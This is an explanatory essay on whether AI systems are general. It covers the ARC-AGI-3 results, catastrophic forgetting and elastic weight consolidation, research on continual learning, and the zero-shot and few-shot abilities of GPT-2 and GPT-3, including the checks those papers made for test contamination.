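ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The test also counts only what a player does in the game, while Chollet's formula includes prior knowledge, and Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like ARC would be unfair for comparing people with systems that had more built-in knowledge than people are born with. Whether knowledge from pretraining counts as built in is debatable, but that knowledge makes Astra's few actions weaker evidence of efficient learning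 than the same number of actions from a person.

Still, Astra did well on private games that, as far as ARC Prize could ensure, its developers had not seen. That is very strong evidence against the idea that a general model can do only the tasks it was trained on. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, which is how ARC Prize thinks earlier models got ahead on the first two versions, but ARC Prize did not raise that suspicion in its September post.

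### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder. He had already told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term AGI because he does not think human intelligence is general either, Columbia Engineering reported.

Chollet's 2019 paper gives a more detailed argument for the same premise. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that, averaged over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other. Any method that learns well, including the brain, must therefore suit some problems better than others. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head or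 picture a shape in four dimensions. Chollet compared the mind to the body, which evolved on the savanna and can also swim and climb Everest, but would not survive on Venus.

Demis Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to a report on Webull, he thought that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence and that the brain is a highly general learning system. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right".

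Hassabis and LeCun could agree on all of Chollet's examples, and on how wide a range of things people can learn, and still disagree about whether to call people "general" or "specialised". Chollet had avoided this dispute over a word by using "generality" for the range of tasks that people can handle. The objection at the start of this section can be put equally well in those terms, as the question of whether a machine can learn unfamiliar human tasks as well as people do.

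On that factual question, LeCun and Hassabis agreed more than their exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and LeCun was also sceptical of large language models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Their views have since diverged. At Google's I/O conference later in 2026, Hassabis said humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and that AGI was possible within five years, while The Decoder reported that LeCun still did not consider current AI intelligent.

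### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some people in the industry think AGI has arrived. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so Huang has a large financial interest in people believing this.

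Bundy criticized AlphaGo for scoring very high on one skill and zero on all the others. Astra writes software, solves research-level mathematics problems and learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. If "general" only means not narrow in Bundy's sense, Astra is general, and so were several earlier models.

Most of those who disagree define AGI more strictly. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School uses the term "jagged AGI" because the models are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others, as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* explains. The same article cites the view that AGI begins when people can trust a system's output without checking it, a standard current models do not meet. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No set of grid games could establish that a system has this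 ability, and the uneven performance of general models on practical work is evidence that they lack it.

The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is therefore partly about the definition. Huang and his critics could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Once they agree on a definition, the answer depends on evidence, such as how often the model makes mistakes and how much help it needs with a new job.

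Chollet's version of the argument is easier to test than most because it implies that researchers can still devise tasks that ordinary people find easy and the best models cannot learn. Twice, a new version of ARC has shown such a gap and models have then largely closed it, the second time in about six months. In September 2026, ARC Prize was considering whether its next tests should measure open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Most people would find those tests hard too, so a low score would no longer show that a model lacks an ability that ordinary people have.

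## Can one network keep many skills?

GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar ARC games without any change to its weights, so the network kept nothing from one game to the next. Continual learning in the weights would mean training on each new game in turn, which runs into catastrophic forgetting. In the 2010s, many researchers saw this problem as a reason to doubt that a single network could ever build up a wide range of skills.

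### The 1989 experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who were testing neural networks as models of human memory, trained a small network on 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 6, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that add 2. After one round on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

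McCloskey and Cohen also repeated an older experiment in which people learned a list of paired items and then a second list that gave the same items new partners. After an amount of practice on the second list that left people remembering about half of the first, the network remembered almost none of it. They tried adding units, changing the speed of training, practising the first list for longer and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough. When they trained the network on both lists together, it learned everything, so it had room for both and had lost the first only because it learned them one after the other.

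### Why training on one task damages another

Each training step reduces the error on the current examples only, and nothing in the calculation refers to earlier tasks.

A hypothetical network has a single weight, w, which training on task A has set to 2, the value A needs. The network is then trained on task B, whose loss, w², is lowest at 0. At w = 2 the slope of w² is 4, so if each step moves the weight by a tenth of the slope, w falls to 1.6, then 1.28, and is about 0.21 after ten steps. The network has lost its skill at A, which was never measured during training on B. In a real network each input uses many units, so most weights serve several tasks and many of them change this way at once.

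Mixing the tasks prevents this, because every step on an A example pulls the weight back. By 2015 researchers had used mixing to train one network to play several Atari games. They first trained a separate network for each game, then trained a single network to imitate them all.

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, thought that mixing experience from different tasks during training was impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount stored would have to grow with each one. They wrote that many people thought forgetting was inevitable in neural networks, and they called the lack of methods for continual learning a key barrier to artificial general intelligence.

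### Elastic weight consolidation

Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, was inspired by studies of mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its brain cells grow stronger and stay that way for months. If researchers erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill.

The method makes some weights harder to change than others. Once the network has learned task A, the program estimates how much A depends on each weight. While the network learns task B, the program minimises

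loss = L_B + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ is the current value of a weight, and aᵢ is its value after training on A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to A, meaning how sharply A's loss rises as the weight moves away from aᵢ. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that are more important to A.

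Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the formula by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data for A and B are independent, one probability distribution contains everything that A's data implies about the weights, so the program can keep the distribution and discard the data. The true distribution is too complicated to calculate, so they approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrow where F is large. Taking the negative logarithm of these bell curves gives the squared-distance penalty.

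For the single weight, with λ = 1, the program minimises w² + (F/2)(w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2F / (2 + F).

- If the weight matters a lot to A, with F = 4, training settles at 1.33. A's loss rises by 0.89, compared with 8 if the weight had gone all the way to 0.
- If it hardly matters, with F = 0.1, training settles at 0.10. B gets almost exactly the value it needs, and A's loss rises by less than 0.2.

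If A's loss really has this shape, training on both tasks together would also end up at 1.33. The method is meant to give the benefit of mixing the tasks without keeping the old examples. A large network has many weights that matter little to A, so training can often learn B without disturbing A much.

### The digit and Atari experiments

The researchers first tried the method on images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order. For a network with no built-in way of handling shapes, each shuffled version is as hard to learn as the original but needs different weights. They trained the network on each version for a fixed time and never trained it on that version again.

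With ordinary training, the error on the first version rose steeply as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first version better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned both. It also learned a long sequence of shuffled versions with only a modest growth in errors, while earlier methods had handled no more than two in a row. The network reused weights between similar tasks. For very different tasks, it used largely separate weights in the early layers and shared those near the output.

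The Atari test was harder. For each experiment, the researchers randomly picked ten games from 19 that DeepMind's Atari player could play at human level when trained on one game at a time. They then trained a single network on the ten games in turn. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned to play several, but its total was lower than that of ten separately trained networks.

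The network also had a good deal of help, with about four times as many weights as the standard Atari player, a few adjustable numbers reserved for each game, a separate store of recent play for each game, and a program that guessed which game was on the screen. Training returned to the same games several times, and the advantage over ordinary training appeared only when protected games came up again. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long a skill would last without practice.

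To find the cause of the shortfall, the researchers randomly changed the weights of a network trained on one game. Changing only the weights that F rated completely unimportant should have been harmless, but it hurt the score as much as changes that merely favoured the less important weights. The method underestimated the importance of some weights. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit images that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly hampers learning new tasks.

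### How foundation models avoided the problem

Developers of language models mostly avoided forgetting without solving it. GPT-3 learned translation and arithmetic together rather than one after the other. Its training text contained both, along with much else, and each small batch of text adjusted the weights for many purposes at once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had called storing and replaying old data impractical, but a company that trains on text can keep the whole collection and shuffle it.

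Developers then freeze the weights before they release the model, so a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake does not change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview in the AI newsletter Transformer, points out that freezing is also a safeguard, because malicious users could otherwise train a model to be racist. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that an update invalidates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside approvals, which all refer to one exact set of weights, and argues that this loss of certification costs more than the computing.

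The mixing is not complete, however, because pretraining often begins with general text and adds more code, mathematics and reasoning later. Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested the effect of order in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* by training language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion weights. Some models spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly on English, while others had English from the start. At all three sizes, the models that began with other data ended up worse at English.

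This is the reverse of forgetting, because the early material damaged later learning. In small image networks the effect shrank sharply as the networks grew. In the language models it did not go away, probably because Harwani and Zheng gave the larger ones more data to learn. They greatly reduced it by mixing again, using a sample of the later English text in about 30% of the steps throughout training. This improved the billion-weight models' English and their average performance on everything they had trained on.

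### Do larger models forget less?

The behavior of language models hints that large pretrained networks retain what they learn. Examples of any one task make up a tiny part of the training text, and the network probably last saw one long before anyone tested it, yet it can often still do the task. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) started from this observation in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* and tested retention directly, mostly with image classifiers.

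Researchers pretrained networks of several sizes on about 14 million photographs, then trained each one to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. After the second group, a network with 5.7 million weights had lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, and one with 86.7 million had lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, a different network lost close to 40% with ordinary training, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% when it replayed stored examples. The large pretrained network also learned ten tasks in a row and lost 1.8% on average.

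Without pretraining, larger networks forgot roughly as much as smaller ones. Ramasesh and colleagues found that in larger pretrained networks, different kinds of images produced patterns of activity that overlapped less, which may explain why training on one kind disturbed the others less.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that forgetting is unavoidable. But the tasks were image classification, similar to what the networks had seen in pretraining, and the networks were tiny by current standards. Later evidence is mixed.

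*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small language models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress when trained further on new text, and that larger models lost a smaller share. Adding just 1% of the old data to the new reduced the damage. But pretraining a large model takes so much computing that the smaller share it lost still took more computing to acquire than the small model's larger share.

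*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a study of how forgetting changes with network size, notes that in some experiments larger networks lost their advantage when training went on for longer. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found something similar in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. After further training, a 160-million-weight model's loss on its old material rose by 3.1, which cuts the typical probability it gives the correct next token by a factor of about 22. The 12-billion-weight model's loss rose by only 0.1, but all the models had trained on similar amounts of new text, so the large one had received far less of it per weight. When trained on more new text, the large models forgot more too, and the paper describes their forgetting as "deferred rather than absent".

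Adding a little new material to a large model may therefore do hardly any harm, but in continual learning the updates never stop.

### What fine-tuning still damages

Developers often fine-tune models, so forgetting matters in practice even for a model that will be frozen afterwards. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open models of up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material, then tested them on 28 existing benchmarks.

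After legal training, one 80-billion-weight model scored 0.4% higher on the usual measures of knowledge and 0.7% higher on those of instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Testing only in English would not have revealed this drop. Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, while training on people's preferences between pairs of answers did less and sometimes repaired earlier losses. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. A general limit on changes to the model reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the gains from fine-tuning, as a uniformly stiff penalty had in the digit experiments.

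Models seem to forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried each method with dozens of settings and compared models that had become equally good at the new task. Performance on unrelated older tests dropped substantially after supervised fine-tuning but barely changed after reinforcement learning.

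They traced the difference to how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers, which they measured by

KL = Σ p₀ · ln(p₀ / p)

where p₀ is the probability the original model gives an answer and p is the probability after training. In a small test, a network had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" 90% of the time and "8" otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers and has no reason to change anything, so KL stays at 0. Supervised examples that insist on "8" might push its probability to 99%, and KL rises to about 3.8 although the network is no better at the task.

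In this test KL, which measures how far training moved the network's answers, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing, which it had also learned in pretraining. In the language models it accounted for 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels so that the answers moved as little as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The size of the movement therefore matters more than the choice of method. This helps explain why developers can use reinforcement learning to add reasoning skills to a model and keep most of its other abilities. It also suggests a limit, because a model must move its answers a long way to learn something very unlike what it already does.

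### Writing new facts into the weights

To test continual learning in a language model, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026) invented facts that no model could know, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They fine-tuned Qwen3, an open model with four billion weights, on twenty such facts, one after another. Then they tested the model on the first nineteen facts, using questions it had not seen in training.

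The final model answered 1% of the questions correctly when each training round repeated the fact in the same words, and 46% when each round used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. The original model answered 91% correctly with the relevant fact in its prompt, although the graders used a looser standard for that figure.

Whether a fact lasted depended on how the researchers taught later facts and hardly at all on how they taught the fact itself. In a follow-up with ten later facts, an early fact survived about 8–9% of the time if the later rounds were repetitive and 44–48% if they were varied. Some of what looked forgotten was still in the network, in a form the model could not use. When the model failed every question about a fact, it often still gave the original statement a higher probability than before it was taught the fact, with a median of 69% of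 the initial gain remaining.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried to stop successive updates from interfering with each other by pushing them into separate parts of the weights. The updates overlapped less, but the score on the harder questions hardly changed (46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the separation).

*CLaaS* (2026) updates a model from feedback on its work while also training it on its past experience. *A Deafening Silence* traces forgetting to the output weights of tokens that never occur in the new text, and its small change to the training procedure reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% across seven models. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design keeps the main network frozen and attaches a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. Sutton, who now runs a company that aims to build continually learning agents, calls catastrophic forgetting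 "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Published tests so far have reduced forgetting but not eliminated it.

### Keeping the memory outside the weights

Most products that seem to remember their users store text in a database and put the relevant parts into the prompt. This doesn't change the network, so it doesn't overwrite what the network has already learned.

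*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent whose software turned the feedback from each task into short written lessons, stored them, and retrieved them when a similar task came up. When the feedback was limited to whether the attempt had succeeded, the agent's success rate rose to 1.6 times that of a system that could look things up but not add to its notes. When the agent also received the correct solution after each failure, its rate was 2.6 times as high, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other system never solved. The notes also worked when the researchers gave them to a different model.

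This still leaves 62 of the 84 tasks unsolved, even with the answers supplied afterwards. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several approaches and found that compressing the text a model carries along made it more efficient but not much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best when facts changed, but was sensitive to errors in the feedback. The study concludes that continual learning consists of several abilities, some of which require changes to the weights, while outside memory is enough for others.

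### Is this the main remaining barrier to general intelligence?

Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to work on this problem, complained that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after a failure, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. In March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that current systems stop learning once people start using them, and that experts have to rebuild them when conditions change. They proposed a controller that would switch a system between learning by observation and learning by action, according to The Indian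 Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The experiments published by October do not support his prediction, but they used small models and public methods, and a company might not publish a method that worked.

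Some people doubt that a solution is needed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI would transform society even without it.

Patel set out the argument for this view fairly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before rejecting it. Employers often say that a new employee is not worth the cost for the first six months. On this argument, a model that could hold six months of work in its context (the text it can draw on at one time) would learn the job without changing its weights. Models use their context far better than they used to, and developers keep making it longer.

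His main objections were that a context that grows with every day of work becomes impractical and that people do not learn that way. They compress their experience, which helps them apply it to new cases. He also thought that developers could not prepare a model in advance for jobs such as building a company or winning an election, because nobody can rehearse them thousands of times in a simulator and the results may take years. The useful information is available only on the job, and a frozen model can't build it into its weights.

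Patel's argument that long contexts won't be enough is a prediction about engineering, and it may prove wrong, as earlier claims about the limits of scaling did. His point about scarce experience is harder to answer. But the written-lessons experiment shows that a model can learn something lasting from a single failure even when its weights are frozen.

### A test over months of work

This dispute mixes two questions, whether a network can add skills through its weights without losing others and whether anybody would notice if it couldn't. One experiment could separate them. Researchers would give copies of a large pretrained model the same job for six months, in an office where the rules, software and clients keep changing. One copy would stay frozen and keep notes. Another would update its weights from its own work, without access to the original training data. The researchers would periodically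 retrain a third on a mix of the old data and the new experience, which is expensive but would show roughly what the weights could hold. A new hire would do the job alongside them.

Every few weeks, the researchers would test all three copies on new work, on what the copies had learned in the first weeks, and on a wide range of unrelated abilities, including those that *CapTrack* found fine-tuning can quietly damage. If the frozen copy kept up with both the retrained one and the new employee, Lambert would be right that scaling is enough. If it stopped improving while the retrained copy kept getting better, Patel would be right that learning has to go back into the weights. The self-updating copy would count as a solution only if it matched the retrained copy without losing older abilities, at a cost low enough to repeat the updates every day.

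## Can a language model do tasks it was not trained on?

Training on a mixture of tasks lets one network keep many skills, but the tasks have to be in the mixture. A critic in 2016 could have called such a network a bundle of narrow systems that share weights. That criticism was harder to make of language models, because people could describe a task in a sentence and get a fair attempt at it, even though nobody had set out to train the model on that task. Since then, people have disputed how good the attempts are and whether the training text already contained the task.

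### Eight tasks, then ten, in one network

Until about 2018, researchers usually trained a separate network for each task, such as translation or summarisation, on its own labelled examples. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a single network on eight tasks at once. It labelled ImageNet photographs, captioned pictures, transcribed speech, marked the grammar of English sentences and did four kinds of translation. Small input networks converted pictures, sound and text into a common form, and a large shared network processed the result. A command such as "To-English" at the start of each output selected the task.

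The network was well behind the best specialists. On English-to-French translation it scored 30.5 BLEU, a measure out of 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one, while the best specialist scored 40.5. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 86%, compared with 95% for the best specialist. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink.

The researchers also trained the same design on one task at a time. Compared with these single-task runs, joint training barely reduced performance on tasks with plenty of data and improved it on those with little. Accuracy on speech, for example, rose from 23% to 41%. Training on photographs also seemed to help with grammar. The network analysed 11.7% of sentences entirely correctly when it trained on grammar alone, 12.7% when it also trained on ImageNet, and 14.5% with all eight tasks. Some of this improvement may reflect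 more training, because the joint runs had a separate process for each task updating the shared weights, while the single-task runs had only one process for a similar number of steps.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) replaced the commands with ordinary questions about a piece of text, such as "What is the translation from English to German?", for ten language tasks. A network could then in principle attempt an eleventh task if somebody phrased it as a question. One network trained on all ten tasks scored 572 out of 1,000, compared with a total of about 586 for ten copies trained separately. Joint training raised the score for extracting kinds of fact that had not come up in training from 15.6 to 34.7, but the translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7.

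### Why predicting the next word is practice at many tasks

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that collecting tasks one by one would take too long. A learning system typically needs hundreds or thousands of examples to learn a pattern that holds for new cases. If the pattern is how to do any task someone describes, each dataset counts as only one example.

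"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, accepted much of the critics' argument. It described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and cited the same reading test with misleading sentences that Marcus had used. But it suggested that much of the trouble came from training on one task with data from one source, a practice developers could change.

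Their alternative was to predict text. A language model estimates the probability of a whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, each given everything before it:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Doing a task means estimating p(output | task, input). A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so it already estimates this probability when the task, input and output are written one after another as ordinary text. For example, if a passage consists of the words "translate to French", an English sentence and its French version, a model that predicts the French version well is translating.

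Web pages often contain examples of tasks such as translation. Radford and colleagues found one in which a man says he hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French: "parfum". Suppose that a network that knows no French gives "parfum" a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a network that knows the word gives it 1 in 2. Their losses on that word are 9.2 and 0.7, so training pushes the network towards learning some French. Pages with a long story followed by a summary, or a question followed by its answer, push it towards learning those tasks too. Nobody has to label the examples or choose the tasks in advance.

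By this argument, a perfect predictor could do any task that people demonstrate in writing, but real training falls far short of producing one. In small preliminary trials, Radford and colleagues found that large enough networks learned several tasks by predicting text, but much more slowly than from labelled examples.

### GPT-2

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They then tested it on standard tasks without any further training.

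GPT-2 was best at answering questions about a passage. On a test called CoQA it scored 55 out of 100, which equalled or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. People scored 89. The researchers noticed that GPT-2 often relied on crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

The network did poorly on other tasks. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after the text, an abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that people online put before a short version. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. They were clearly worse without the abbreviation, so the network had at least learned what usually follows it. The network also answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could search documents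 answered 30% to 50%.

GPT-2's ability to translate French into English was surprising because OpenAI had filtered non-English web pages out of its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 1/500 of the amount used in earlier research on translation without paired examples. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU, ahead of several systems built for that purpose, although the best of them had reached 33.5.

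### One task, three prompts

GPT-3 followed in 2020, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it in three ways that have since become standard. Here is a prompt for one of their tasks, which is to recover a word after somebody has put a random symbol or space between its letters:

```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
g.a/r!d e.n = garden
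m/o.t h!e.r = mother
w.i/n!t e/r = winter
c!a.n/d l!e =
```

The model continues the text from the last equals sign, and the right continuation is "candle". This is a *few-shot* prompt, because it contains a few solved examples. If "garden" were the only solved example, it would be a *one-shot* prompt, and if the prompt had only the instruction and the unsolved word, it would be *zero-shot*. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, whereas in fine-tuning developers change the weights, usually with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of one task.

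On this task, GPT-3 got 8% right from the instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Few-shot prompts usually held between 10 and 100 examples, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,400 words. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot or even zero-shot scores were the fairest comparison with people, who are often given only one example of a new task, or none.

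### GPT-3 beside the specialists

GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but over a hundred times as many weights. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that people had linked to, and most of the rest from books and Wikipedia. About 93% of the words were English. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million weights, and the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, noted that GPT-3's ability to do new tasks from few or no examples was mostly absent in GPT-2.

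The table compares GPT-3's few-shot score on each of ten tasks with the best score Brown and colleagues found for a system trained on that task. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-3 | Best specialist in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Practical questions about everyday objects (PIQA) | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| Translating French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Translating English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 |
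| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| Questions about a passage, in conversation (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Harder school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| High-school English reading exams (RACE) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 won three of the ten comparisons, but two of those wins need qualification. Brown and colleagues doubted that the French-to-English score it beat was the best available, and some of the web pages behind the everyday-objects test were in GPT-3's training text. The trivia result is more impressive, because the specialist system could search 21 million documents while GPT-3 relied only on its weights.

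GPT-3 did no better on the word-meaning test than the 50% expected by chance, and rephrasing the prompt did not help. Its smaller versions also scored at chance on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the final round of that test, GPT-3's score was less than halfway from chance to the best specialist's score. Both tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was bad at this because it processes text only from left to right, while many of the specialists used networks that process text in both directions.

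In 2020, specialized systems were still the better choice for anyone who needed one of these tasks done well. But on SuperGLUE, a standard collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the overall score of BERT-Large, a well-known network trained on 125,000 examples. The best specialized system was still far ahead, scoring 89.0 to GPT-3's 71.8. GPT-2 could already switch from trivia to translation when someone changed a few lines of its input text, but it did both badly. GPT-3 could switch in the same way and sometimes came close to the specialized systems.

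### Was it only recall?

GPT-3 was trained on text from a large part of the web, so it may have seen the test questions or very similar ones. If so, it may have been recalling answers rather than doing new tasks. Brown and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They described a range of possibilities, from recognising examples almost identical to the training text, through recognising a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to learning a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's position in this range probably varied from task to task.

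The simplest objection is that the answers were in the training text. Radford and colleagues checked this for GPT-2 by counting how many eight-word sequences in several common tests also appeared in its training data. On average, 3.2% did, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the tests' own official training sets. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, removing every overlapping example lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

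It was harder to rule out that GPT-3 had seen its tests during training. OpenAI had meant to delete all the tests from the training text, but a bug left some of them in, and training the model again would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues flagged every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and scored GPT-3 on the rest. They flagged more than half of the examples on a quarter of the tests, yet most scores hardly changed. Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading tests, for instance, the training text contained the passages but not the questions and answers. But it also contained 132 items from a well-known set of 273 pronoun puzzles. Brown and colleagues dropped five other tests because the training text contained nearly all of them.

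This is decent evidence against word-for-word copying, but the developer did the checking, and a search for identical runs of words misses paraphrased questions. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that the unflagged examples might have been easier, which would hide some of the effect, though they thought this unlikely.

Newly invented tests avoid most of these problems. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 randomly generated sums, and it got all the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones, and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. They found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. Some of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was trying to add rather than recalling answers. The 13-billion-weight version got only about half of the two-digit sums right. Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on made-up words.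 Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other. The sentence is clumsy, but it shows that the model had used the definition and guessed a past tense.

The scrambled-word scores are weaker evidence than they look. Brown and colleagues argued that GPT-3 learned these tasks from the prompt, since it could hardly do them without examples. But the scores would also rise if the examples only made clear which of its existing skills to use, and GPT-3 could have learned to ignore stray punctuation from web text. It also got less than 1% right when asked to spell reversed words forwards, even after a hundred examples. If it could learn any simple rule from a prompt, it should have learned that one. The failure is partly explained by the fact that the network receives text in chunks of most of a word rather than separate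 letters, which made the rule less simple for it than for a person. The experiment by Chan and colleagues with randomly labelled characters is better evidence, because the network could not have learned the labels beforehand.

The evidence is much stronger for recent models. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. GPT-6 Astra learned the private games of ARC-AGI-3, which are newer still and have no text to memorize, in fewer moves than most people. Similar problems in training may have helped in both cases, just as people prepare for the Olympiad by working through old problems. But the results show that these systems can do more than return answers they have already seen.

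### What became of Etzioni's tests

In 2016 Etzioni said that no program could pass an eighth-grade science exam, or read a chapter and answer questions about it. He told Scientific American that the best entries for his institute's prize used statistics to make educated guesses and did not reason through the problems.

In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported that Aristo, a system built at Etzioni's institute, had scored 91.6% on New York State's eighth-grade science questions, up from 59.3% for the best system in 2016. Aristo also scored over 83% on the twelfth-grade questions.

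Aristo combined eight programs that each tried to answer the question. Some searched science texts for sentences or words that went with an answer, and others reasoned over stored facts. Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, contributed most to its performance, while the hand-built reasoning programs that the project had worked on for years added comparatively little. The researchers had fine-tuned the language models first on school reading exams and then on thousands of science questions, and gave them relevant sentences from a search along with each question. So the first system to pass was specialized, but it relied mainly on adapted general pretrained networks.

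Aristo's pass covered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. It could not read diagrams or write explanations.

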